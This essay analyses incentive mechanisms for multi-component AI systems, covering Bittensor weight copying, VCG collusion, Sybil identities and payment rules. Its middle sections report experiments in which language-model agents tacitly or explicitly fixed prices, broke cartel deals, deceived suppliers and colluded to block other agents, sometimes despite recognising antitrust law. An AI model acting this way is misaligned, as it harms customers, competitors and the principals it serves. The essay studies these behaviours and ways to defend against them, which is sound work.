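These simulations are useful for choosing settings, but they assume that honest validators give correct weights, apart from random noise. If most real validators prefer answers that merely look right, the median will be wrong in the same direction. A careful validator that gives a higher score to a miner with better but plainer answers will then lose the weight above the median and part of its income. The full penalty is the network's default, although Bittensor acknowledges that it may be undesirable for validators that explore promising new miners.

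### Why copying pays

Validators are supposed to test miners, but each earns more if its weights match the consensus. The weights are public, so a validator can skip the tests and copy other validators' weights.

Suppose two miners have consensus weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and earn those shares of miner pay. An honest validator runs its own tests and gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The rule clips the 0.7 to 0.6 and leaves the 0.3 unchanged, so only 0.9 of the validator's weight counts. A copier that submits 0.6 and 0.4 loses nothing. If the copier and the honest validator each hold a small share of the stake and the other validators are close to the consensus, the honest validator earns about a tenth less per token of stake than the copier, and it also has to pay for its tests.

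Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide updated in August 2026, says that many large copiers calculated the stake-weighted median from the published weights and submitted it as their own. This earned them more per token than any honest validator. Opentensor adds that higher returns attract delegated stake, so copiers also gain votes.

If validators who copy the last consensus held more than half the stake, their weights alone would keep the median almost unchanged, whatever the other validators discovered. A miner that had stopped doing good work would then keep earning the same share.

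### Concealing the weights

Bittensor's main defence, called commit-reveal, hides the weights until they are out of date. In the version Opentensor proposed in 2024, each validator first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and reveals the weights later. A copier then sees only old weights. If the miners' performance has changed since, the copied weights will differ from the new consensus and the copier will earn less.

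Opentensor proves that honest work can earn more than copying in an example where the miners' performance flips at random each round. The result covers a single round and requires testing to cost less than a copier loses on average by using old weights. Opentensor proposed concealing weights for tasks such as weather prediction, where true quality eventually becomes known. It recommended peer prediction for text summaries and images, but the network's current specification still pays validators through bonds and the median.

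Opentensor also tested concealment using about two days of real weights from 30 subnets in May 2024. It added a simulated copier with 5% of the stake to each subnet, lengthened the concealment period step by step, and compared the copier's income per token with the median validator's.

- In 20 subnets, a long enough concealment period reduced the copier's income below the median validator's. In the other 10, no period that Opentensor tried was long enough.
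- Only five subnets needed no more than one scoring round, or about 72 minutes. Others needed most of a day.
- In no subnet did copying become less profitable than giving up and delegating to another validator. Validators typically keep 18% of what their delegators earn, so that would have required the copier's income to fall to 82% of the median. In several of the subnets where concealment worked, it was still about 95%.

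These comparisons leave out the cost of testing miners. A copier that loses 5% of its income but pays nothing for evaluation may still net more than an honest validator. Concealment made copying less attractive, but in this test it did not make honest validation clearly the best choice.

The early version also had a loophole, because validators had to reveal their weights themselves. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that a validator could wait for the others to reveal theirs, then withhold its own if revealing them would lower its score. Validators now encrypt their weights with a time lock that nobody, including the validator, can open until an independent network called Drand publishes the key on schedule. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the introduction of encrypted weights to December 2024.

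Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* lists concealment as on by default for new subnets, while the *Commit Reveal* guide lists it as off. Both give the standard concealment period as one round, which was long enough in only five subnets in 2024.

A longer concealment period makes new miners wait longer for their scores to count, and the network may remove them before that happens. Concealment also does nothing if the miners' ranking is stable. Bittensor writes that "nothing can prevent weight copying" in that case, and it advises subnet owners to demand continuous improvement so that old scores become inaccurate. This may be a good policy anyway, but the defence therefore works worst for a task that a few miners already do well.

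#### A larger penalty for late copiers

Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposes a supplement called liquid alpha. It updates bonds with highly rated miners faster, instead of updating all bonds at the same speed. When a miner suddenly improves, validators that noticed it first should gain more at the copiers' expense.

In a simulation with three validators and four miners, one validator copied the consensus five rounds late. When one miner's score jumped by 0.5, liquid alpha reduced the copier's share of validator pay from 0.0071 to 0.0053, about a quarter. When the score rose by only 0.1, the reduction was 6%, and after eight rounds liquid alpha was helping the copier.

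On historical data, the method shortened the necessary concealment period by 15% to 53% in eight subnets. The results exclude subnets where neither concealment nor liquid alpha penalised copying enough to discourage it. According to Bittensor's *liquid alpha enabled*, the method also depends on a newer, optional way of calculating bonds, which a subnet's owner must first switch on.

### What nearly two years of payments looked like

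Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined how the network distributed its money. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so they may have a conflict of interest. They collected 6.66 million daily records for 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets then active, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. For each subnet, they calculated how closely stake, reward and a measure of performance moved together.

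| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that stake determines earnings and that the network rewards quality only weakly, especially among miners. The figures support this conclusion less well than they seem to.

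The performance measure for miners is trust, which Bittensor's specification defines as the fraction of a miner's stake-weighted score that remains after clipping. It therefore measures agreement among validators. If every validator gives a mediocre miner a weight of 0.01, clipping removes nothing and the miner's trust is 1. Suppose another miner gets 0.3 from validators with 40% of the stake and 0.1 from the rest. Clipping lowers the 0.3 weights to 0.1, so its trust is 0.56, but it still earns ten times as much as the first miner. A weak correlation between trust and reward is thus compatible with a network that pays good miners well.

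The stake correlations are also hard to interpret. A validator's bonds are proportional to its stake by design, so a high correlation would appear even if every validator were honest. A miner's own stake does not enter the formula for its pay, so a correlation between the two needs another explanation. Successful miners may keep the tokens they earn, or owners with a lot of stake may run validators that favour their own miners. The second explanation would be much more worrying, but we cannot tell from the correlations which is right.

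Lui and Sun's findings on concentration are more convincing. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. Some concentration is expected because miners don't need stake, but among validators alone the top 1% still held a median of 66%. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Yuma Consensus depends entirely on the holders of most of the stake being honest, and in many subnets only a few wallets held that majority.

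They suggest two kinds of repair. The first bases part of miners' pay on trust, which raised the correlation between trust and reward by 0.36 in their most extreme simulation. Because trust measures agreement, this might mainly reward miners whose work nobody scores unusually high. The second counts each wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile. That would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%, if large holders don't split their stake among several wallets.

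#### After the redesign

Lui and Sun's data end the day before the February 2025 redesign, when encrypted weights were only about two months old, so their study can't show how well either change worked. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* (2026) gives some later figures but does not repeat the comparison of stake, performance and reward. Gaspar works for the crypto broker FalconX, owns a company that sells data about Bittensor's subnets, and discloses that he benefits from interest in the network.

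According to Gaspar, the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the circulating tokens in many subnets. This suggests that concentration persisted after the redesign, although token holdings are not the same as validators' stake.

More recently, many subnets have hardly paid their miners. Since November 2025, the network has given more new tokens to subnets that attract more investment than they lose. When miners sell their earnings, the sales count as lost investment, so a subnet's owner can gain by destroying the miners' pay. On 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of it, and only 20 were destroying none. In those 67 subnets, even perfectly accurate scores would have determined how to divide at most 1% of the miners' intended pay.

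Sales to outside customers would be a useful check on the validators' scores, because customers lose their own money if the work is bad. So far, sales are small compared with the token subsidy. Gaspar puts the network's revenue at a little over $17 million a year, and the tokens it was issuing in March 2026 were worth about $440 million a year.

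## Collusion among components

VCG payments make honesty A's best choice whatever B reports, but they don't stop A's owner from paying B's owner to change B's report. Peer prediction has a similar gap, because reading the draft is C's best choice only if D reads it too.

Owners can coordinate by explicit agreement. The owners of A and B might exchange messages and promise not to work for less than 60. Each then has a reason to cheat, because asking for 59 would win all the work. A side payment can remove this temptation. For example, A's owner could pay B's owner to quote a high price and leave the work to A.

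Tacit coordination needs neither messages nor payments. Suppose two solvers that compete every round both charge a high price, share the work and earn 25 each. If one undercuts the other, it earns 50 in that round. The other then drops to the competitive price for good, and both earn 5 a round from then on. Let δ be the value of next round's income relative to this round's. Keeping the price high pays if

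25 / (1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 25/45, or about 0.56. Two solvers that care moderately about future income can therefore keep prices high without ever making a deal, and the principal has no deal to discover.

### How A and B break the VCG rule

B's true cost is 15. In the table, A and C report their costs honestly and B reports various amounts.

| B's reported cost | Payment to A | Payment to C | Total | Principal keeps |
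|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the truth) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 | −10 |

A's payment is 85 minus the largest surplus possible without A. When B claims a cost of 70, that surplus falls from 70 to 15 (90 − 70 − 5), so A receives 85 − 15 = 70. The principal hires the same team and gets the same answer, but pays 100 for work worth 90.

A's profit rises from 5 to 60. The lie costs B nothing, because the principal wasn't going to hire B anyway, so A's owner can probably buy B's help for a small part of the extra 55.

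Only the two solvers can profit this way. If B is honest, no false reports by A and C can raise their joint profit, and the same is true of B and C if A is honest. The principal should therefore worry most about collusion between components that can replace each other. Competition between those components was supposed to keep payments down. According to *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008), a cartel that can coordinate its members' bids and share the proceeds behaves in a sense like a single agent, so the principal may have no real competition between its two solvers.

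### Why posted prices survive

Green and Laffont proved in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that if the possible preferences are varied enough and participants can pay one another, no efficient mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy also resists coalitions. All such mechanisms, including VCG, make one participant's payment depend on what the others report.

Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, asked which collusion-resistant rules are available if the principal gives up efficiency. In their setting, the rule accepts or rejects each agent, and each agent's only private information is its value for being accepted. They require that no two agents can raise their combined profit by lying, even with side payments. The only rules that meet this condition are posted prices, where each agent gets a take-it-or-leave-it offer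 that doesn't depend on anyone's report. Posted prices also resist larger coalitions, so any rule that resists collusion by pairs resists collusion by groups of any size. Goldberg and Hartline credit Schummer with a similar earlier result, that a deterministic, bribe-proof rule must offer each bidder a constant price.

Their proof is for buyers, but the same argument works for sellers. Under a rule that makes individual honesty best, a small lie costs the liar very little. If A's owner slightly exaggerates A's cost, it loses the job only when the job was barely worth having. The loss is at most the size of the lie times the change in A's chance of being hired. Now divide a large lie into *k* equal steps. To prevent joint gains, a partner's gain at each step can't exceed the liar's loss, so over all the steps

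partner's gain ≤ (1/*k*) × (size of the whole lie) × (change in the liar's chance of being hired)

Since *k* can be as large as we like, the partner can't gain at all. It can't lose either, because if it did, the opposite lie would produce a gain. One agent's report therefore has no effect on another's profit, so posted prices are the only option left.

In the example, the principal could offer 20 each to A and C and keep 50, which is more than it would keep under VCG. But as with any fixed price, the principal would lose a good team if A's cost turned out to be higher than the offer.

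A rule that turns to B when A refuses would break the condition. Suppose A's cost were 18 and B's were 12. The pair would earn more if A refused and B took the 20. This doesn't hurt the principal, who pays 20 either way and still gets a draft. The theorem's condition rules out every joint gain from lying, including harmless ones, so a principal can reasonably accept a rule that breaks it in this way.

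However, guessing prices in advance can lose much of the possible revenue. Goldberg and Hartline consider a seller with unlimited copies of a product who knows only that each buyer's value lies between 1 and 100. In the worst case, posted prices earn at most about 22% of what the best single price would have earned. They also design auctions that, with high probability, resist coalitions up to a certain size. These auctions work when a few bids have little effect on the market as a whole, so they don't help when there are only two solvers.

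Colluders may not trust one another. In *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024) study rules for charging blockchain transaction fees, and count only collusion that is incentive-compatible and worthwhile for all its participants. With a single bidder, posted prices that aren't too high are still the only honest rules that resist even this weaker kind of collusion.

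### Which groups of checkers can truthful scoring resist?

Checkers can also coordinate their verdicts, most simply by always reporting "pass". *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) removes the reward for this by using at least four checkers. With four, a checker earns a substantial payment only if exactly two of the other three agree with it, so unanimous verdicts earn almost nothing. Even good work has occasional faults, so honest checkers will sometimes split three to one, and the three who agree get paid.

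How much such payments can achieve depends on who colludes and whether the colluders can compensate one another.

| Colluders | Side payments | What the payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all using the same strategy | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium of this kind |
| Everyone, with different strategies agreed before reading | No | Some lying equilibria remain, but honesty can be made an equilibrium that none of them improves on for everyone |
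| Everyone, after comparing what they found | No | No strict incentive to be honest |
| Up to half | No | Honesty is usually best whatever the other colluders report |
| All but one | Yes | Honesty can still be the group's best choice, but at a high cost |
| Everyone | Yes | Nothing |

If more than half the checkers collude, no payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, resisting colluding groups of less than a third of the checkers cost almost nothing extra, but the cost rose exponentially for larger groups. Protection cost more at every group size if the colluders could share their income.

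One honest checker can be enough here because it has read the same draft as the colluders, so its verdict is evidence about what they found. In VCG, nobody else's report is evidence about B's private cost, which is why a single bribed solver can ruin the mechanism.

The scheme relies on that outside evidence and on everyone knowing the probabilities of good and bad work. It also assumes that colluders either base their reports only on quality or always give the same report, so it doesn't cover checkers that all pass the longest drafts.

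### Language models that keep prices high

By 2020, economists had shown that simple pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without communicating. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a similar market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Copies of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, repeatedly set prices with access to their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The researchers prompted "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to consider only the present.

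| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient model and a simple learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A large and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
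| Five patient models | 3% |

The patient pairs' explanations for their prices included avoiding a price war. This tacit coordination appeared without any instruction to collude. The main findings also held for GPT-5-mini, which responded to instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions are useful when the principal writes the prompts, but an untrusted component's owner writes its prompt.

Models can coordinate on more than price. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much to supply and divided markets among themselves. The survey also warns that monitors may miss coordination.

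In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers and five buyers traded for 30 rounds, mostly using GPT-4.1. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, while pressure to raise profits increased it. These comparisons are useful, but the market was unusually favourable to collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), a study of whether collusion lasts once its causes are gone, points out that each seller had only one lot to sell per round, so a seller couldn't gain extra sales by undercutting the others.

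### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, lets them make explicit deals by email in Vending-Bench Arena. Each model starts with a little money, runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals, and tries to finish a simulated year with the most money.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks that each bought for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

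Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed splitting up the products or setting minimum prices anyway.

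Several Claude models have formed or joined cartels. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to initiate price collusion in Vending-Bench Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

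By contrast, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games in September 2026 without colluding. Andon Labs counted about thirty times that Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games, so a model evidently doesn't need a cartel to do well. All three models still deceived their suppliers.

These results come from a few games with different sets of rivals, so we can't use them to estimate precisely how often each model would collude. But they are evidence against both the claim that capable models inevitably form cartels and the claim that they never will. The improvement in Opus 5.5 is only partly reassuring for a principal with untrusted components, because a component's owner can run an older model or instruct a new one to cooperate with its rivals.

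More encouragingly, explicit agreements without side payments were unstable, as one would expect when each member can gain by cheating. A principal can try to make them even less stable.

### Keeping partners apart

Tacit coordination depends on meeting the same partner again. If the principal draws two solvers at random from a large pool for each job, a solver that undercuts its partner may not face retaliation for a long time. Let *q* be the chance that the same two meet in any later round, and suppose other solvers don't retaliate on the partner's behalf. With the profits used earlier, undercutting gains 25 now and loses 20 at each later meeting. The high price survives only if

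25 ≤ *q* × 20 × δ / (1 − δ)

At δ = 0.9, *q* must be at least 0.14, so pairs that meet less often than about one round in seven should return to competing.

Random matching also helps with checkers. If 30% of a large pool belongs to a single cartel, all four members of a random group will be colluders less than 1% of the time.

The experimental evidence for changing partners is weaker than it first appears. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion*, two firms run by GPT-6-Luna set prices for 30 periods in each of five markets. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. In three markets, both firms' prices settled in a band around the monopoly price. The experimenters then ran each of these three markets for another 10 periods with the same firms, with one replaced, and with both replaced.

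| Firms replaced | Periods in which both firms stayed in the band |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| One | 9 of 30 |
| Both | 1 of 30 |

Replacing firms ended the coordination, but only because the new firms started with prices above the monopoly level. A principal who judged success by the number of cartels broken would count this as a success despite paying more. Replacing firms lowers prices only if the new firms are willing to compete when they enter.

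Hiding the components' identities from one another is a weaker defence. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the Arena models coordinated prices even though they wrote under pseudonyms. A component can make an offer without revealing who it is. To prevent agreements, the principal would have to stop all contact between components, and it can't control what their owners say elsewhere. Jurca and Faltings point out that colluders who all follow the same strategy don't need to know one another, since they can read the strategy on a public blog.

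### Deposits and rewards for informers

A principal can also reward colluders for reporting each other. Suppose A's and B's owners each lodge a deposit *D*, and the first to report a plan to collude receives the other's deposit. A would earn 60 if B claimed a cost of 70, and A's owner offers B's owner a share *s* of that. B's owner will keep quiet only if *s* is at least *D*. A's owner will keep quiet only if 60 − *s* is at least *D* + 5, because A would still earn its honest profit of 5 after reporting the plan. No share satisfies both conditions if *D* exceeds 27.5.

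If the two expect 100 such jobs, each deposit must exceed 2,750. Long-lived cartels are worth more to their members, so breaking them up takes larger deposits, which small honest owners may not be able to afford.

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a scheme for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. An informer receives the deposits of all the other colluders, but it must also make a second deposit, which it loses if its report proves false. The scheme hides the informer's identity with ring signatures, which show that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one.

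Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents controlled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Groups of two to five agents could collude by reserving tasks for one another or blocking other agents' paths. The system completed 70.5% of its tasks without collusion and 62.3% when two agents colluded to block others. A valid report of the blocking brought completion back to 70.5%. But Liu and colleagues assigned an informer in every run with reporting, so this result shows what happens after a report, not whether an agent would choose to make one.

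When colluders reserved tasks for one another, the completion rate rose to as much as 73.5%, but this left the other agents worse off. A principal that watched only the system's output would have missed the collusion or even welcomed it.

The experiments that varied the deposit are more informative about the agents' own choices. With no deposit, all three models always colluded. At a randomness setting of zero, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the highest randomness setting tested, collusion fell close to zero for all three models only with deposits of 3,000 to 4,000. These deposits are substantial, since an honest agent earned about 7,000 per run.

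Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the scheme one at a time:

| Part removed | Effect on the collusion rate |
|---|---|
| Deposit for honest service | 100% for every model |
| Reward for reporting | ChatGPT rose from 53% to 67% at a deposit of 500, and DeepSeek rebounded to 53% at a deposit of 4,000 |
| Informer's anonymity | DeepSeek rose from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000 |

All three parts seem to matter, although DeepSeek's rebound at a very high deposit is hard to explain as a response to incentives. The theorem requires each deposit to be at least half the total profit from all tasks. The simulation had 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each, so if all of this were profit, each deposit would have to be at least 50,000. The recommended deposit is 2,000. The models were probably reacting to the threat of a penalty, and a more calculating agent might still collude.

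In a small physical test without the scheme, one robot arm offered a robot car a share of the profits for blocking another arm, and the car auctioned its help. With the scheme in place, the agents said they would not collude, and some offered to inform on others.

The scheme needs an honest manager who can verify reports. It pays only for reports made before any damage occurs, and the manager confirms them by checking whether the accused agents do what the informer predicted. If the agents abandon the plan, the informer can lose its deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that the informer would then receive the deposits that colluders had lodged with one another, but a cartel need not use such deposits.

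Rewards for informers work best against explicit agreements, which leave messages or payments as evidence. B's claim that its work costs 70 isn't proof of collusion by itself, because the work might really cost that much. When high prices arise tacitly, there may be no agreement to report.

### Does diversity prevent collusion?

Drexler, who co-wrote the agoric systems papers, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion can readily be avoided, even among superintelligent question-answering systems. He proposed using many systems that differ in their training, knowledge and objectives, and limiting their communication and shared history. Joint deception is then fragile, because it requires systems with little in common to cooperate, and one that refuses can expose the rest.

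Components with different owners may still not be diverse. Hundreds of owners might rent the same few models, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Two copies of one model can each guess what the other will do without communicating.

The experiments by Keppo and colleagues support parts of both positions. Differences in patience, data and type of algorithm weakened coordination, and five sellers stayed close to the competitive price. But three sellers raised prices more than two did, so adding a competitor doesn't always lower prices. A difference in model size hardly weakened coordination, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. In the summer Arena games, models from three different companies still tried to fix prices.

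Drexler's argument is therefore most convincing when the principal chooses the systems and controls how they communicate. An open market may attract many owners without giving the principal either kind of control. Even if many accounts bid for a job, the principal can't verify that they run on different models.

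## One owner behind many identities

A principal that can't tell which models its components run on usually can't tell who owns them either. In a Sybil attack, one owner presents several identities as independent parties. This resembles collusion, but the owner doesn't need to find partners, share the profit or worry about informers.

Sybil identities also weaken the defences against collusion. A cartel that runs 30 of 100 checkers will rarely hold every seat in a random group of four. If it can register 400 more accounts for free, it will run 430 of 500 checkers and hold every seat more than half the time.

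### Why an open network can't count its owners

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a participant in a network could tell whether two strangers are separate parties. The participant can rely on a trusted authority, test the strangers itself, or accept those that other strangers vouch for.

A test can prove that two identities have different owners only if it sets a task that one owner couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. An owner with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pose as ten participants. The tests must also run at the same time, because otherwise one machine can pass them one after another under any number of names. If three accepted identities can admit a newcomer by vouching for it, an owner with three can admit as many more as it likes.

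Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under conditions that no large network can realistically meet. All participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity at the same time. Equal resources are especially unlikely in AI, where one owner may have a data centre and another a single rented model.

Some networks implicitly rely on an authority. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates those addresses. If the allocation method changes, the network may lose its protection against one owner using many identities.

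### Copying a component

Suppose A's owner registers an identical copy of A, and the principal pays each component its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the components could join. The team still produces 90. C adds 30 unless it joins before all three solvers, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so it gets 22.5. The solvers split the remaining 67.5 equally, and A's owner collects two of the three shares.

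| Identities run by A's owner | A's owner gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 16.5 | 24 |
| 4 | 52 | 13 | 25 |

With four identities, A's owner reduces B's pay to 13, less than the 15 that B's work costs. If B then leaves, A's owner can delete the copies and collect 75, the Shapley value of a sole solver.

*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the simplest case, in which two sellers offer the same data and each gets half the payment. If one seller adds a copy, its share rises to two-thirds. The experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using two parties' data. As one party added up to four replicas of its dataset, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell.

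Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this problem is general when components have diminishing returns. Copying never reduces the copier's total Shapley value, and as copies are added the total approaches what the component would produce alone, which is 60 for A. The example doesn't quite meet their condition, because A contributes more with C than without it. But the proof only needs A's average contribution to fall as other components are added, and it does, from 60 with none to 45 with one and 0 with two.

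Designers of AI systems still use the plain Shapley value. *DAO-Agent* (2025), a design for coordinating AI agents without a central owner, pays each agent according to its Shapley value and uses a cryptographic proof to show that the coordinator calculated the payments correctly. The proof does not show whether one owner runs many of the agents.

#### Rules that don't reward copies

Han and colleagues compare the Shapley value with two alternatives. The Banzhaf value is a component's average contribution over all possible teams of the others, equally weighted. For A, this is (60 + 0 + 90 + 0) / 4 = 37.5. Adding a copy of A doubles the number of teams, but A contributes nothing to the new ones, which include the copy, so each identity gets half as much. Their own proposal, the Robust Shapley value, gives less weight to small teams, where a copied component looks most valuable.

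| Rule | A's owner, before and after one copy | B, before and after | Total paid, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 35 → 45 | 35 → 22.5 | 90 → 90 |
| Banzhaf | 37.5 → 37.5 | 37.5 → 18.75 | 97.5 → 82.5 |
| Robust Shapley | 25 → 25 | 25 → 12.5 | 70 → 60 |

Under both alternatives, A's owner earns nothing from the first copy and loses income from further copies. Disguised copies don't help much either, because the owner gains at most what the altered copies add.

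The main sacrifice is that payments no longer add up to the value of the work. Under the Banzhaf value, the principal would pay 97.5 for an answer worth 90. Under the Robust Shapley value, total payments never exceed what the work is worth but are often less.

These rules also don't protect B. Under the Robust Shapley value, a single copy costs A's owner nothing and pushes B's pay below its cost. If B leaves, A's owner can again delete the copy and collect 75. The rules remove the immediate profit from copying, but an owner who can wait may still use copies to drive out a competitor.

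### Splitting one supplier into two

An owner can also split its work across several identities. Suppose one owner supplies a solver at a cost of 10 and a checker at a cost of 5, and the only competitor offers both for 40. The principal uses VCG, which pays each identity its reported cost plus the surplus it adds.

| Identity | Surplus leaving out its cost | Largest surplus without it | Payment |
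|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and checker under one name | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Solver under its own name | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Checker under its own name | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The owner gets 40 under one name and 65 under two, so its profit doubles from 25 to 50. Its package saves the principal 25 compared with the competitor, and VCG credits each identity with the full saving because the package needs both. If the owner claims that the solver is two agents, a drafter and an editor, the total payment rises to 90. A fourth identity would raise it to 115, more than the answer is worth.

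If one owner ran all ten agents in the earlier chain, it collected 110 from the principal instead of the 20 it would have received under one name.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, found the same problem in auctions where bidders want combinations of goods. In their example, one bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival would pay 12 for the pair but nothing for a single good. Under VCG, the first bidder pays 12 for both goods if it uses one name, but 10 (5 for each) if it uses two.

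They proved that no efficient auction can make honest bidding under a single name everyone's best choice. The same numbers show why:

1. If two separate bidders each offer 7 for a different good, they must win, because 14 is more than 12. Either would still win with any offer above 5, so an honest auction can charge each of them only about 5.
2. A single bidder who wants both goods can pretend to be these two. To remove its reason to do so, the auction must charge it no more than about 10.
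3. Now suppose that this bidder really values each good at 5.5. The rival should win, because 12 is more than 11. But the bidder can claim a value of 7 for each good, win both and pay about 10 for goods worth 11 to it.

*False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (2010) lists later auction rules that do resist false names in various settings. This theorem implies that they must sometimes sell to the wrong bidder.

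VCG itself is safe against false names when each extra participant adds less value the more participants there already are. Interchangeable solvers meet this condition. If one owner ran both A and B, it could admit to owning both and collect 85 under VCG, because the principal would have no other solver, and false names couldn't earn it more. The condition fails for a solver and a checker that need each other. A composite system usually has both kinds of relationship, so it may be open to copying and splitting at once.

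#### Penalising large teams

Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team*, designed a rule that makes it unprofitable for an owner to split into several identities. The rule doubles a team's total cost for every member after the first, then hires the team with the lowest adjusted cost. If the principal needs both a draft and a check, it pays the owner 40 under one name and only 25 under two.

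The rule penalises honest teams just as much. It treats the ten-agent chain, which costs 10, as if it cost 5,120. The principal would therefore hire the single agent that does the job for 20 and pay it 5,120, the highest bid at which it would still have won. Iwasaki and colleagues prove that every rule that resists this kind of splitting can overpay by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of components.

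The second rule also works when owners have several separate components. It sets a maximum price in advance and may hire nobody if that maximum is too low.

Posted prices are simpler, but the principal has to attach them to jobs. If it offers 20 to every identity that submits a draft, an owner can collect more by submitting copies under extra names. If it offers 20 for one draft and 20 for one check, an owner who does both gets 40 under any number of names. This works as long as only the principal can define the jobs.

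### Why proportional pay works for computing power

Bitcoin pays its miners, who use computing power to secure the network, without knowing how many owners there are. A miner's expected reward is its share of the total computing power:

share of *i* = *h*(*i*) / (sum of everyone's *h*)

where *h*(*i*) is the computing power that *i* contributes. Splitting *h*(*i*) among several accounts doesn't change its sum, so the owner gets the same total.

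*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) compares this rule with alternatives. Suppose an owner with 4 units of computing power faces one competitor that also has 4.

| Pay in proportion to | Owner's share under one identity | Owner's share under four equal identities |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50% | 50% |
| Its square root | 50% | 67% |
| Its square | 50% | 20% |

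Paying owners in proportion to the square of their contribution discourages splitting but rewards merging. If two owners with 2 units each face a competitor with 4, merging raises their joint share from 33% to 50%. The paper proves that proportional pay is the only rule that resists both splitting and merging while ignoring names, charging no one and always handing out the whole reward. The proof assumes that miners care only about average income. Miners who dislike risk will pool their resources if one winner takes the whole reward by lottery, as in Bitcoin. Dividing each reward among all miners in proportion to their resources removes this reason to pool.

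Proportional pay suits computing power because two machines can do twice the work of one, and an owner who wants credit for a second machine has to provide it. But a second copy of A's draft takes almost no effort to make and adds no value. If the principal paid components in proportion to their value when tested alone, A and B would each get half and C would get nothing. Adding one copy of A would then raise its owner's share to two-thirds.

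The principal could pay for a quantity whose total stays the same when an owner splits it among several identities, such as hours of computing time, but components would earn more by wasting that time. Numerai instead multiplies each score by the stake behind it, so an owner gains nothing by dividing one stake among identical models. This protection comes from the stake rather than from any property of the predictions, and it makes income depend on wealth as well as skill.

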